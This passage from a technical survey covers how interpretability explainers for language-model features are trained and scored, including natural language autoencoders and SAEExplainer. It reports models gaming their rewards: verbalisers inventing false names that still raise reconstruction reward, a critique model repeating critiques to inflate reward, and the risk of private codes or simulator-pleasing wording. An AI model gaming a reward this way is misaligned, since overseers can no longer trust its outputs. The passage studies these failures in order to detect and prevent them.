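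SAEExplainer's labels outscore the default labels by 10 to 27 points, and those of the better of the two stronger models by 3 to 9. The small leads are uncertain. In a significance test on layer 15 of Llama, the lead over GPT-5's labels was 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 9.7. But GPT-5's labels scored 52.5% in that test and 54.5% in the main comparison, and using the higher score would reduce the lead to 3.9. The researchers didn't test the 2.7-point lead over Claude's labels on this layer, but an interval of the same width around it would include zero.

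Comparing training stages on the same layer suggests that the reward produced most of the improvement. The explainer did worst after the warm-up alone. The first DPO round raised generative accuracy by 26%, and the second raised it further. One feature's description began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten sentences written from it activated the feature strongly enough. After the first round, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and eight of the ten sentences succeeded. After the second, it mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all ten activated the feature strongly enough.

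The warm-up still affected the results. He and colleagues had 15,000 features to divide between the warm-up and two rounds of DPO. They got better results from using 10,000 for the warm-up and the same 5,000 for both DPO rounds than from using 5,000 new features at each stage. They suggest that a weaker warm-up produces worse candidates, and therefore worse preference pairs.

The trained explainer was also less likely to give similar descriptions to dissimilar features. The researchers compared 2,000 Llama features and took the 10% of pairs whose decoder directions were least alike. They counted how many of those pairs were also among the 10% with the most similar descriptions. The share was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. The expected share would be 10% if descriptions were unrelated to directions, so the default labels did worse than chance.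 Many of them were broad phrases such as "technical terms related to web development and design", which can make dissimilar features sound alike.

### How close the reward is to the test

The reward and generative accuracy are very similar. For both, a language model writes texts of 15 to 30 words from the description, and the researchers record how strongly the feature responds. He and colleagues used different prompts for the two, so the explainer couldn't just adapt to one prompt. But they trained SAEExplainer for nearly the same task as the test, while GPT-5 and Claude wrote their labels without such training.

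Selecting for wording alone can produce gains of this size. As the previous section described, Pepper and colleagues raised a generation score by 10 points by choosing among paraphrases of the existing labels. Their score counted any activation as a success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a fairer test of SAEExplainer would generate six versions of each of Claude's labels and use the reward to choose between them. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the 3-to-9-point lead comes from a better understanding of the features.

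The reward and generative accuracy differ in a way that makes the result more convincing. The reward is the highest activation over four texts, so it ignores how reliably a description works. If the texts from one description reach 40, 0, 0 and 0, and those from another reach 30 every time, the first description gets the higher reward. But if the feature's recorded maximum is 50, generative accuracy would be 25% for the first description and 100% for the second. SAEExplainer's higher accuracy therefore means that its descriptions became more reliable, although the reward does not directly measure reliability.

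A small human evaluation gives more independent support. For each of 50 features, three people read a description and two similar texts, then chose the text that activated the feature. They chose correctly for an average of 43.7 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's labels, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with the default labels. Guessing would give 25. The inactive texts were hard negatives, which the reward never uses, so the large gain over the default labels is probably real. The three-feature lead over Claude's labels could be chance, because the sample is so small.

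Some texts activated features far above their recorded maximum. SAEExplainer described one Gemma feature as relating to the programming language Dart and several of its components. A text written from this description mentioned five of these components in one sentence and reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. For a Llama feature, the description was about film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles reached 12.4, more than four times the recorded maximum of 3.0.

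He and colleagues take these cases as confirmation that the explainer has gone beyond the labels it learned from. That seems right for the Dart feature, whose default label was about web development and produced a text with no activation. But a recorded maximum covers only the texts that someone ran, so exceeding it isn't remarkable in itself. The texts that exceeded it were also unusually dense with possible triggers. A description that leads a writer to pile up triggers may be a poor guide to the ordinary texts on which the feature is active, yet the reward keeps rising with activation. Capping the reward at the recorded maximum would remove the incentive to push activation beyond it.

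The researchers found some evidence of this problem. When they increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose while a score based on interventions fell. They concluded that selecting for maximum activation narrows the meaning of the descriptions. A simulation score would be a useful check because it uses existing texts.

### Rewarding descriptions for rebuilding an internal state

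Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to describe whole internal states instead of single features. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of models that they train together. One model, the verbaliser, receives an internal state $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and produces a vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, which should match the original state. The verbaliser's reward is based on the squared error,

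$$R = -\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2,$$

and for open models the researchers trained it with GRPO. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same texts.

Like a simulator, the reconstructor turns text back into numbers that the researchers can compare with real ones. But a simulator stays fixed while the explainer trains. The reconstructor adapts to whatever the verbaliser writes, so it and the verbaliser could develop a private code. The reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people, or even to be about the state.

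Two measures keep the text readable. The first is a warm-up, in which the verbaliser learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each state. In early experiments without the warm-up, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The second is the KL penalty, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes as a trade-off between the reward and staying close to the warm-up's writing style. Bazzani and Mossing used a coefficient of 0.01 in their version. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against the texts carrying information in a private code.

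They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

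The texts contain useful information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the verbaliser's text already mentioned the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's state, and about half the time the model switched to the new rhyme.

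However, many of the details are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and recommended reading the texts for recurring themes. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

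Chalnev independently developed a similar method and was less optimistic about the results. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev calls the outputs plausible but "very lossy" and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the state.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported worse results later in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. For each of the four verbalisers that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. They also retrained the method on three models and found that as reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing defects increased, but the texts also became more useful for answering questions about the source.

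In one example, the source text gives the real name of a person whose stage name is "Jonn Hart". The verbaliser's text correctly conveys that a real name is about to appear or has just appeared, but it contains three different invented names. A wrong name still carries the information that the state involves a person's name, which brings the reconstructor's vector closer to the original. A false detail can therefore receive a higher reward than no detail.

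### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that this weakness comes from the reward itself. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify a state, but not whether its claims about the state are true. In their example, a text says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough to identify the state. If so, removing the claim about bad news or replacing it with a false one would not make the reconstruction worse.

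The rhyme experiment seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, since changing a word in the text changed what the model did. They reply that the new word selects a different region of the model's internal space, and that the intervention, not the reconstruction score, showed what that region does. This is a fair reply. The experiment supports one particular text, but training never rewarded the verbaliser for passing such a test.

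Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims and found that, on average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the reward has some connection with truth. But removing a false claim related to the source hurt more than removing an unrelated false claim, as it would if the reward depended on closeness to the right topic. All the deleted claims were about the source text. Nobody tested claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most in a safety investigation.

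Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar criticism on one released pair of models, using the reconstructor to measure which of two texts better fitted a state. The original text scored better in all 320 comparisons with a text about a different conversation. When the alternative was the original with one claim changed to something false, the original scored better only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

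A weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï treats the verbaliser's own text as the true account, although such texts often contain false claims. In some comparisons, the edit may have replaced one false claim with another, in which case the original wouldn't be expected to produce a better reconstruction. The experiment clearly shows that these texts identify states, but its estimate of how badly they separate true claims from false ones is less certain.

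The criticism applies only partly to simulation scores. A false claim about what activates a feature can lower the score, but only if one of the scoring texts exposes the mistake. The altered texts in Denamganaï's experiment test for small errors much as hard negatives do. Like reconstruction, a simulation reward doesn't test claims about what a feature does inside the model.

### Changing the reconstruction reward

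Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to using a single best guess. Suppose a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out half of these directions. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the smallest expected squared error is the same with or without the description, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

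An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and has it remove the noise. If the noise makes "right" look like "up", the word "horizontal" in the text is enough to distinguish them, so the text earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. The reward doesn't check claims against the source, so false details can still increase it.

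Bazzani and Mossing found a further reason not to rely on the reconstruction reward alone. During training, they tracked several practical tests, such as whether the texts revealed when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Scores on all the tests rose during the first 100 updates. After that, scores on these two fell while the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that the verbaliser replaced information useful to a reader with details that helped the reconstructor more.

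The researchers also rewarded true claims directly, using Claude Opus 4.8 to check each text against the source and several likely continuations. Applying this reward throughout training made the texts vague, but using it only for a final 50 updates made the claims substantially more accurate. Most other results held up, although the verbaliser became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had artificially added to the model's state.

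## Descriptions that score well without being right

Anthropic's verbalisers wrote false details that could still raise their reward, and simulation scores can also reward flawed descriptions. A description can name the right word but omit the relevant context, cover two possibilities when only one is true, or use wording that happens to suit the simulator. Researchers have seen some of these faults in trained explainers. Others follow from how the scores work, but nobody has yet shown that training produces them.

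### Naming the word without its context

Bills and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 that responds to the phrase "don't stop", and they noticed that GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that this neuron is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that a description covering every "stop" still gets a high score.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't", and all activations and predictions are either 0 or 1. Out of $N$ tokens, the neuron is active on $A$, the simulator predicts activity on $P$, and $H$ tokens are in both groups. The correlation is then

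$$r = \frac{NH - AP}{\sqrt{A(N-A)\,P(N-P)}}.$$

Suppose 20 of 500 held-out tokens are active, all of them "stop" after "don't", and "stop" appears nowhere else. For the description "the word 'stop'", $A$, $P$ and $H$ are all 20, and the score is 1.00. The correct description, "'stop' after 'don't'", gets the same score. Adding 400 tokens that include 20 uses of "stop" without "don't" before it raises $P$ to 40 for the broad description and lowers its score to 0.70, while the correct description still scores 1.00.

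When active tokens are rare, the formula is close to the square root of precision times recall. A description that covers every active token scores about 0.71 if half the tokens it covers are active, and about 0.32 if a tenth are. This is a large penalty for breadth, but as with the "month names" description earlier, it depends on what the random excerpts contain. A word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has less than a 5% chance of appearing in five random excerpts of 95 tokens each.

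Without those cases, the broad description may even score higher than the correct one, which is harder for a simulator to apply because it requires checking the previous word as well. If the simulator misses "don't" in two of the 20 cases, the correct description scores 0.95 on the original 500 tokens. Best-of-k selection would then keep "the word 'stop'", and fine-tuning would teach the explainer to write more descriptions like it.

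Detection and fuzzing have the same weakness. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) examined a feature that had perfect scores on both and was active on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest". In the same excerpts, the feature was inactive on several other such words, some before the active word and some after it.

Broad descriptions also occur in trained explainers. After the warm-up on Neuronpedia labels, the explainer that He and colleagues trained described one feature as "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the ten texts written from this description activated the feature strongly enough. After two rounds of preference training, the explainer described the feature as the tags for superscript text, and all ten texts activated it strongly enough. This explainer had learned its broad descriptions by imitating labels, not from a simulation score. The evidence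 for explainers trained on simulation scores is less direct. Choi and colleagues used their descriptions to investigate and steer Llama, and concluded that they needed more precise descriptions and a score based on precision. Their reason was that steering also depends on knowing the related contexts in which a neuron is inactive.

The remedy is to add hard negatives to the scoring texts. For the "stop" neuron, these would be sentences with "stop" but no "don't". EleutherAI suggests several ways to make them automatically, such as swapping the active token for a synonym that leaves the feature inactive, or having a language model rewrite the surrounding context. Asking a model to write near misses from scratch is less promising, because models often fail to produce text that almost contains a concept. EleutherAI tried using texts from features with similar decoder directions, but similar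 features are often active on the same text. Running the subject model on each proposed negative solves this, since it shows whether the feature is inactive.

For features that depend on short phrases, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaced English descriptions with token patterns that can include wildcards. A program can match a pattern like "don't stop" against a large body of text without a simulator, which takes less compute and makes precision easy to measure. The paper left measuring the precision of arbitrary English descriptions to future work.

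Some features have no boundary that a short description could capture. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini texts that activate a feature, without any description, and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the model doesn't explain these failures, because people who compared the new texts with real examples rated 79% of those that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable", against 83% of those that did activate it.

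One known cause of overly broad descriptions is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive where a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. "Mathematics" would then be too broad, but a correct description would have to list the exceptions. Hard negatives lower the score of every reasonable description of such a feature, so a low score after adding them may reflect the feature rather than a poor explainer. In early experiments, though, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic description to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt made its texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general.

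### What the token alone predicts

OpenAI's 2023 work included a baseline that shows how much a score depends on context. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the team made a table of a neuron's average activation on each token and predicted activations in new text by looking up each token's average. They also had GPT-4 describe the tokens with the highest averages, which gave a description based on token identity alone.

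In the 900-token example, the table would contain 0.5 for "stop", because the neuron is active on half of its occurrences, and 0 for everything else. Its predictions correlate with the real activations at 0.70. The description "the word 'stop'" gets the same score, because correlation is unaffected by whether the prediction for "stop" is 0.5 or 1. No prediction that ignores context could score higher on those 900 tokens, because the average activation is the best guess for a token when nothing else is known. Only a score above 0.70, such as 0.95, is therefore evidence that a description captures something about context.

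In the original 500 tokens, the table would already score 1.00, and no description could beat it. A lookup score close to 1 means either that the neuron responds to tokens regardless of context or that the texts contain no cases that would reveal its dependence on context. In practice, the table has to come from texts other than those used for scoring. It has no entry for words missing from its source texts, so it will score somewhat below this ideal.

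Comparing scores with the baseline also helps to find interesting neurons. One of the OpenAI researchers used token baselines to pick out neurons with less trivial behaviour, including some that are active on similes. A simile depends on how words are combined, which a table of single words would mostly miss.

A list of tokens is the correct description of some neurons and features, such as the Llama neuron that responds to the letters "ab". EleutherAI tested for such cases in GPT-2 by selecting features that had no more than 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then put each of those tokens among 19 randomly chosen ones, twice per token, and measured how often the feature was still active. A feature that is still active in a meaningless sequence doesn't depend on context. The sample was 1,000 features from alternate layers, and a substantial share of those in the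 early layers passed.

This test is a better way to decide whether to accept a list than a general rule against lists. A model's working on Neuronpedia shows an example of such a rule, an instruction to write a description of 3 to 20 words that focuses on patterns instead of just listing tokens. The top tokens of the feature being described were mostly forms of "menu", but also included the fragments "ár" and "TAR". The instruction makes "menus" the obvious description, which leaves out the fragments. If the feature is active on all of these tokens in any context, a list would be more accurate.

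### Covering two possibilities at once

An explainer sometimes has exemplars that fit two readings equally well. Suppose it can't tell whether a neuron is active on A or on B, and the scoring texts have 900 tokens, 20 of them A and 20 of them B. The formula above gives these scores:

| Description | Neuron active on A only | Neuron active on B only | Neuron active on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
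| "A or B" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the neuron is active on only one of A and B, naming one at random scores 0.49 on average, while "A or B" always scores 0.70. Naming one gives a higher expected score only if the explainer is more than about 71% sure of it. With four equally likely readings, a single guess scores 0.23 on average and the full list scores 0.48, a proportionally larger difference. The score can therefore reward an explainer for listing possibilities instead of choosing one.

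Whether training encourages hedged descriptions depends on the method. GRPO responds to the average advantage. If a group contains "A", "B" and "A or B", the hedged description has an advantage of 0.33 whichever reading is right. The other two have an average advantage of −0.16 across the two cases, so training makes them less probable. In DPO, "A or B" scores higher than "A" as often as it scores lower, and the size of the difference doesn't count, so training favors neither overall.

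Best-of-k selection favours specific descriptions over hedged ones. If the explainer names A or B at random in each sample, the better of two samples scores 0.74 on average and the best of five scores 0.97. Both are higher than the hedge's score, so the descriptions selected for fine-tuning will mostly be specific. Selection has this effect only if the scoring texts contain both A and B. If they contain only the one on which the neuron is active, the hedge scores 1.00, the same as the correct description.

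A reward based on the highest activation in generated texts is even more lenient. A writer given the description "A or B" can put both into one sentence, and a feature for A will respond as strongly as it would to A alone. He and colleagues used this kind of reward, and some of their explainer's descriptions list several triggers, such as the one that named Dart and its components. But nobody has tested whether each of those components activates the feature, so this isn't evidence of hedging. So far, hedging by explainers of neurons and features is only an inference from how the scores work.

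Models that write critiques have shown a related fault. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. The reward rose, but performance on benchmarks fell. When the researchers switched to a measure that also takes precision into account, the model began, after long training, to repeat identical critiques, which again raised the reward.

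A description with "or" in it can also be true. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows a neuron that is active on six unrelated short phrases, so a description that names only one of them is too narrow. Choi and colleagues found this error in their database, where neurons described as biblical were sometimes active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that these neurons may help represent several concepts.

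Researchers can tell a true "or" from a hedge by deleting one alternative and scoring the description again. In the table, removing B raises the score from 0.70 to 1.00 if the neuron is active only on A, but lowers it from 1.00 to 0.70 if the neuron is active on both. The texts must include examples of every alternative, which someone may have to write or search for. *NeuronScope* revises descriptions in a similar way. It starts with deliberately broad descriptions, splits them into their simplest parts, groups the parts by meaning, and refines each group using the neuron's activations.

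### One description for many features

Broad descriptions also cause a problem when researchers search a large collection of features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that many SAE features have the same description as other features. On average, a description provided only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. In an SAE with 16,384 features, identifying one takes 14 bits, so a description that provides 70% of them (9.8 bits) leaves about 18 candidates.

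McCann also proves that detection scores are unaffected when features share a description. Detection scores each description on texts chosen for one feature. If two features share the description "legal terms", and it separates each feature's activating texts from random text, both get a high score. A researcher who later searches for "legal terms" can't tell which of the two features is relevant.

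McCann's remedy is to score how well a description distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. In practice, this means including texts that activate the neighbours but not the feature, which are another type of hard negative. Training can also reduce the problem, as it did for He and colleagues' explainer, even though its reward didn't compare features with each other.

### Formulas that miss the wrong breadth

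Some scoring formulas can also give a wrong description a perfect score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes a hypothetical neuron that is active on pictures of pets and a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets perfect recall because it covers all three pets, and "dog" gets perfect precision because the neuron is active on both dogs.

The paper tests for this more generally with two sanity checks. Both start from labels that say which inputs fit the correct description. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. Each time, the score should fall by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula passes if this happens for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language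 models and in simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the percentages for real neurons.

| Formula | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random texts | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
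| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |

Correlation passes the extra-labels test on random texts but fails it on a mixture of top and random texts. The paper's mixture had equal numbers of each, whereas four-fifths of Choi and colleagues' excerpts were top ones, which should make overly broad descriptions even harder to detect. The paper suggests that correlation's failure on the mixture explains why an earlier audit found so many errors in OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions. AUC and balanced accuracy, the usual measures for detection, also fail the extra-labels test.

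Balanced accuracy barely penalizes an overly broad description when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and a description matches those 100 and another 100 by mistake. Half of balanced accuracy comes from the 99,900 inactive texts, and the description is right about 99.9% of them, so the score drops only from 1 to 0.9995. Correlation drops to 0.71 because half of the description's positive predictions are wrong.

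One objection to the extra-labels test is that overly broad descriptions in practice include related things, as "animal" does, rather than random ones. The researchers therefore repeated the test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. In another experiment, they paired neurons whose function was known with correct and incorrect descriptions, and measured how consistently each formula ranked the correct pairs above the others. Correlation on random inputs scored highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the top-and-random version.

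Scores based on generated texts have the opposite bias and favour narrow descriptions. The paper attributes this to labels that are incomplete from the start, which restrict such methods to formulas that fail the missing-labels test. Training an explainer on a generation score should therefore make its descriptions narrower. He and colleagues saw signs of this when they used the reward to select from more candidates.

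These results favour scoring on random text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also found much lower scores on random text than on the top-and-random mixture, although its learned features still did better than the alternatives it tested. However, scoring on random text is expensive for rare features. If a feature is active in one excerpt out of a thousand, it takes 25,000 random excerpts to get about 25 active ones, which would cost about 23 cents per description at the price Choi and colleagues paid for simulation. Checking 1,000 finished descriptions would be affordable at about $230, but scoring all 23 million candidates would cost over $5 million. It is therefore more practical to add hard negatives during training and use random text for a final check on a sample.

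### Scores that don't depend on the description

Chen (October 2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules can get high scores on public evaluation data without using the description. The rules rely only on how the test items were built.

One set of items came from fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the activating texts had been cut to 17 tokens around the point where the feature was most active. In 91.3% of them, the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions.

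Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code. When Chen assumed random positions for the incorrect marks instead, the rule got 0.880, and its lead could have been chance. But another rule, counting the marks, doesn't depend on those positions, and it got 0.969. Incorrect items had 3.6 marks on average and correct ones had 1.9.

The same problem took other forms in EleutherAI's scoring library. In the current version, every incorrect item has a mark in the same position, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The library also used the same random seed to choose examples for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples. A description could therefore score better by repeating what was in them.

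Simulation scores have a related weakness because the top-and-random mixture contains two very different kinds of text. Suppose the 500 tokens from the first example come from ten 50-token excerpts, five of which contain four active tokens each. A simulator that predicts 1 on every token of those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else scores 0.20. A description of the five excerpts' general topic could be enough to get this score, even if it didn't indicate which tokens were active.

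In OpenAI's 2023 data, each neuron's five most active excerpts come first in the file. Chen found that predicting activity on every token in those five excerpts scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. But the comparison shows that an overall score of 0.2 is not evidence that a description identifies the right tokens.

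The overall correlation can be split into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the real and predicted averages is $r_b$, and the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average is $r_w$. In the topic example, the predictions don't vary within an excerpt, so the first term is zero and all of the 0.20 comes from the second. Reporting the two terms separately would show how much of a score comes from finding the right tokens.

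To see whether scorers can succeed without these shortcuts, Chen cut new texts at random points for 49 features. The best rule based only on position scored 0.015. Two models scored much higher with the real descriptions than with descriptions swapped between features, so both were clearly using the descriptions. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from differences within excerpts. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively.

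Jev's scores were lower on the new texts for 44 of the 49 features. The ranking of the features was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not show that shortcuts change which features look well described. The shortcut may not account for the whole drop, because the length and mixture of the texts had also changed.

When training an explainer, the important comparison is between descriptions of the same feature. A rule that ignores the description gives them all the same score, so it can't directly favour a bad one. It can still do harm if a simulator relies on it, because the descriptions' scores will then be closer together and harder to rank. Chen found the same best description on both sets of texts for 36 of 49 features, when chance would give about half. But the best description differed between two halves of one set about as often as it did between the two sets, so the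 test was too noisy to show whether the shortcut had changed which descriptions came out best.

A simulator can learn to rely on such a shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from descriptions and Neuronpedia's texts, which are cut around the strongest activation. It scored 0.526 on new features, and the same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On texts cut at random points, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193. Training a simulator on texts cut around the strongest activation therefore risks producing one that makes little use of descriptions. No one has shown that an explainer has learned to write bad descriptions from this kind of data.

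### Wording that suits the simulator

A simulator that does use the description may still respond to wording in ways that people don't. Choi and colleagues warn about this for their fine-tuned simulator, and it matters more when the highest-scoring description is selected from many candidates. Suppose the candidate descriptions of a neuron vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.10, and their scores also vary by 0.05 because some wording suits the simulator better. If both are normally distributed and independent, the best of 25 will score about 0.22 above the average, with about 0.18 coming from quality and 0.04 from wording.

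That is a small share for one round of selection. But certain wording raises scores consistently across neurons, unlike random variation, so an explainer can learn to use it. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring descriptions makes this wording more common among the candidates in the next round of training. Reinforcement learning could go further, because it can keep making such wording more probable as long as the score rises.

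A second simulator that doesn't share the preference would show a gain of only 0.18. When Choi and colleagues switched to a prompted 70B simulator, their explainer's relative lead over the human expert barely changed, from 11% to 12%. The method creates a risk of this fault, but so far nobody has clearly observed it in a trained explainer.

Two simulators can also share a preference, especially if they learned from similar text. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting the activations that people would predict from a description and training the simulator on those. The score would then come closer to measuring what a reader learns. Atkinson and Feucht point out that many of the best-scoring descriptions from 2023 are extremely vague. They also quote an argument that if people need special training to understand descriptions, a programming language might be better than English, because its meaning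 is fixed.

### Checks before trusting a high score

Checking a few hundred descriptions for most of these faults takes little compute, even when checking every candidate during training would take too much.

- Add hard negatives for each description, including texts that activate similar features, and run the subject model to confirm that the feature is inactive on them. If the score drops sharply, the description is probably too broad.
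- Score the same descriptions with a second simulator, preferably from another model family and without fine-tuning on similar descriptions. Compare the ranking and the relative gain, because the scores themselves will differ.
- Swap descriptions between features and score them again. The scores should fall close to zero, as they did for Jev. Any score that remains comes from the texts or from something the descriptions have in common.
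- Limit the length, and delete each alternative in turn to see whether the score falls. In May 2025, Neuronpedia began telling its explainer to be more concise and to leave out phrases such as "phrases related to". A strict word limit can also cut a correct list short, so features that pass the scrambled-text test need an exception.
- Have people predict which of several similar texts activates the feature, using only the description, as He and colleagues did for 50 features.

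## Separating real score gains from noise and selection

An explainer's average score can rise even if its descriptions are no better and none of them exploits the simulator. The scoring excerpts may happen to suit the new descriptions, or the researchers may have used the same excerpts to choose the best candidate descriptions and to calculate the reported scores.

### How much scores vary

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from ETH Zürich, measured this variation using SAE features from two subject models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per test. It computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its description.

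The researchers changed one part of the process at a time:

- **Corpus:** a mixed collection called the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Excerpts:** five random draws, each taking 10 of the feature's 100 most strongly activating texts.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases, scored on the same texts.

In the first three tests, the explainer also wrote a new description each time. Only the wording test kept the description's meaning fixed.

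The researchers summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose scores differ between features with a standard deviation of 0.2. If repeated scores of the same feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ICC is only 0.31. An ICC of 0 means that a feature's score in one condition doesn't help predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when scores vary more within a feature than between features. The researchers call an ICC below 0.5 poor.

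| What changed (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores changed little when descriptions were paraphrased but greatly when the excerpts were redrawn. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

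Feature rankings were just as unstable. On average, fewer than one of the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw was also in the top ten in another, which is no better than chance. Under paraphrase, the overlap was about seven of ten for Pythia and nine of ten for Apertus.

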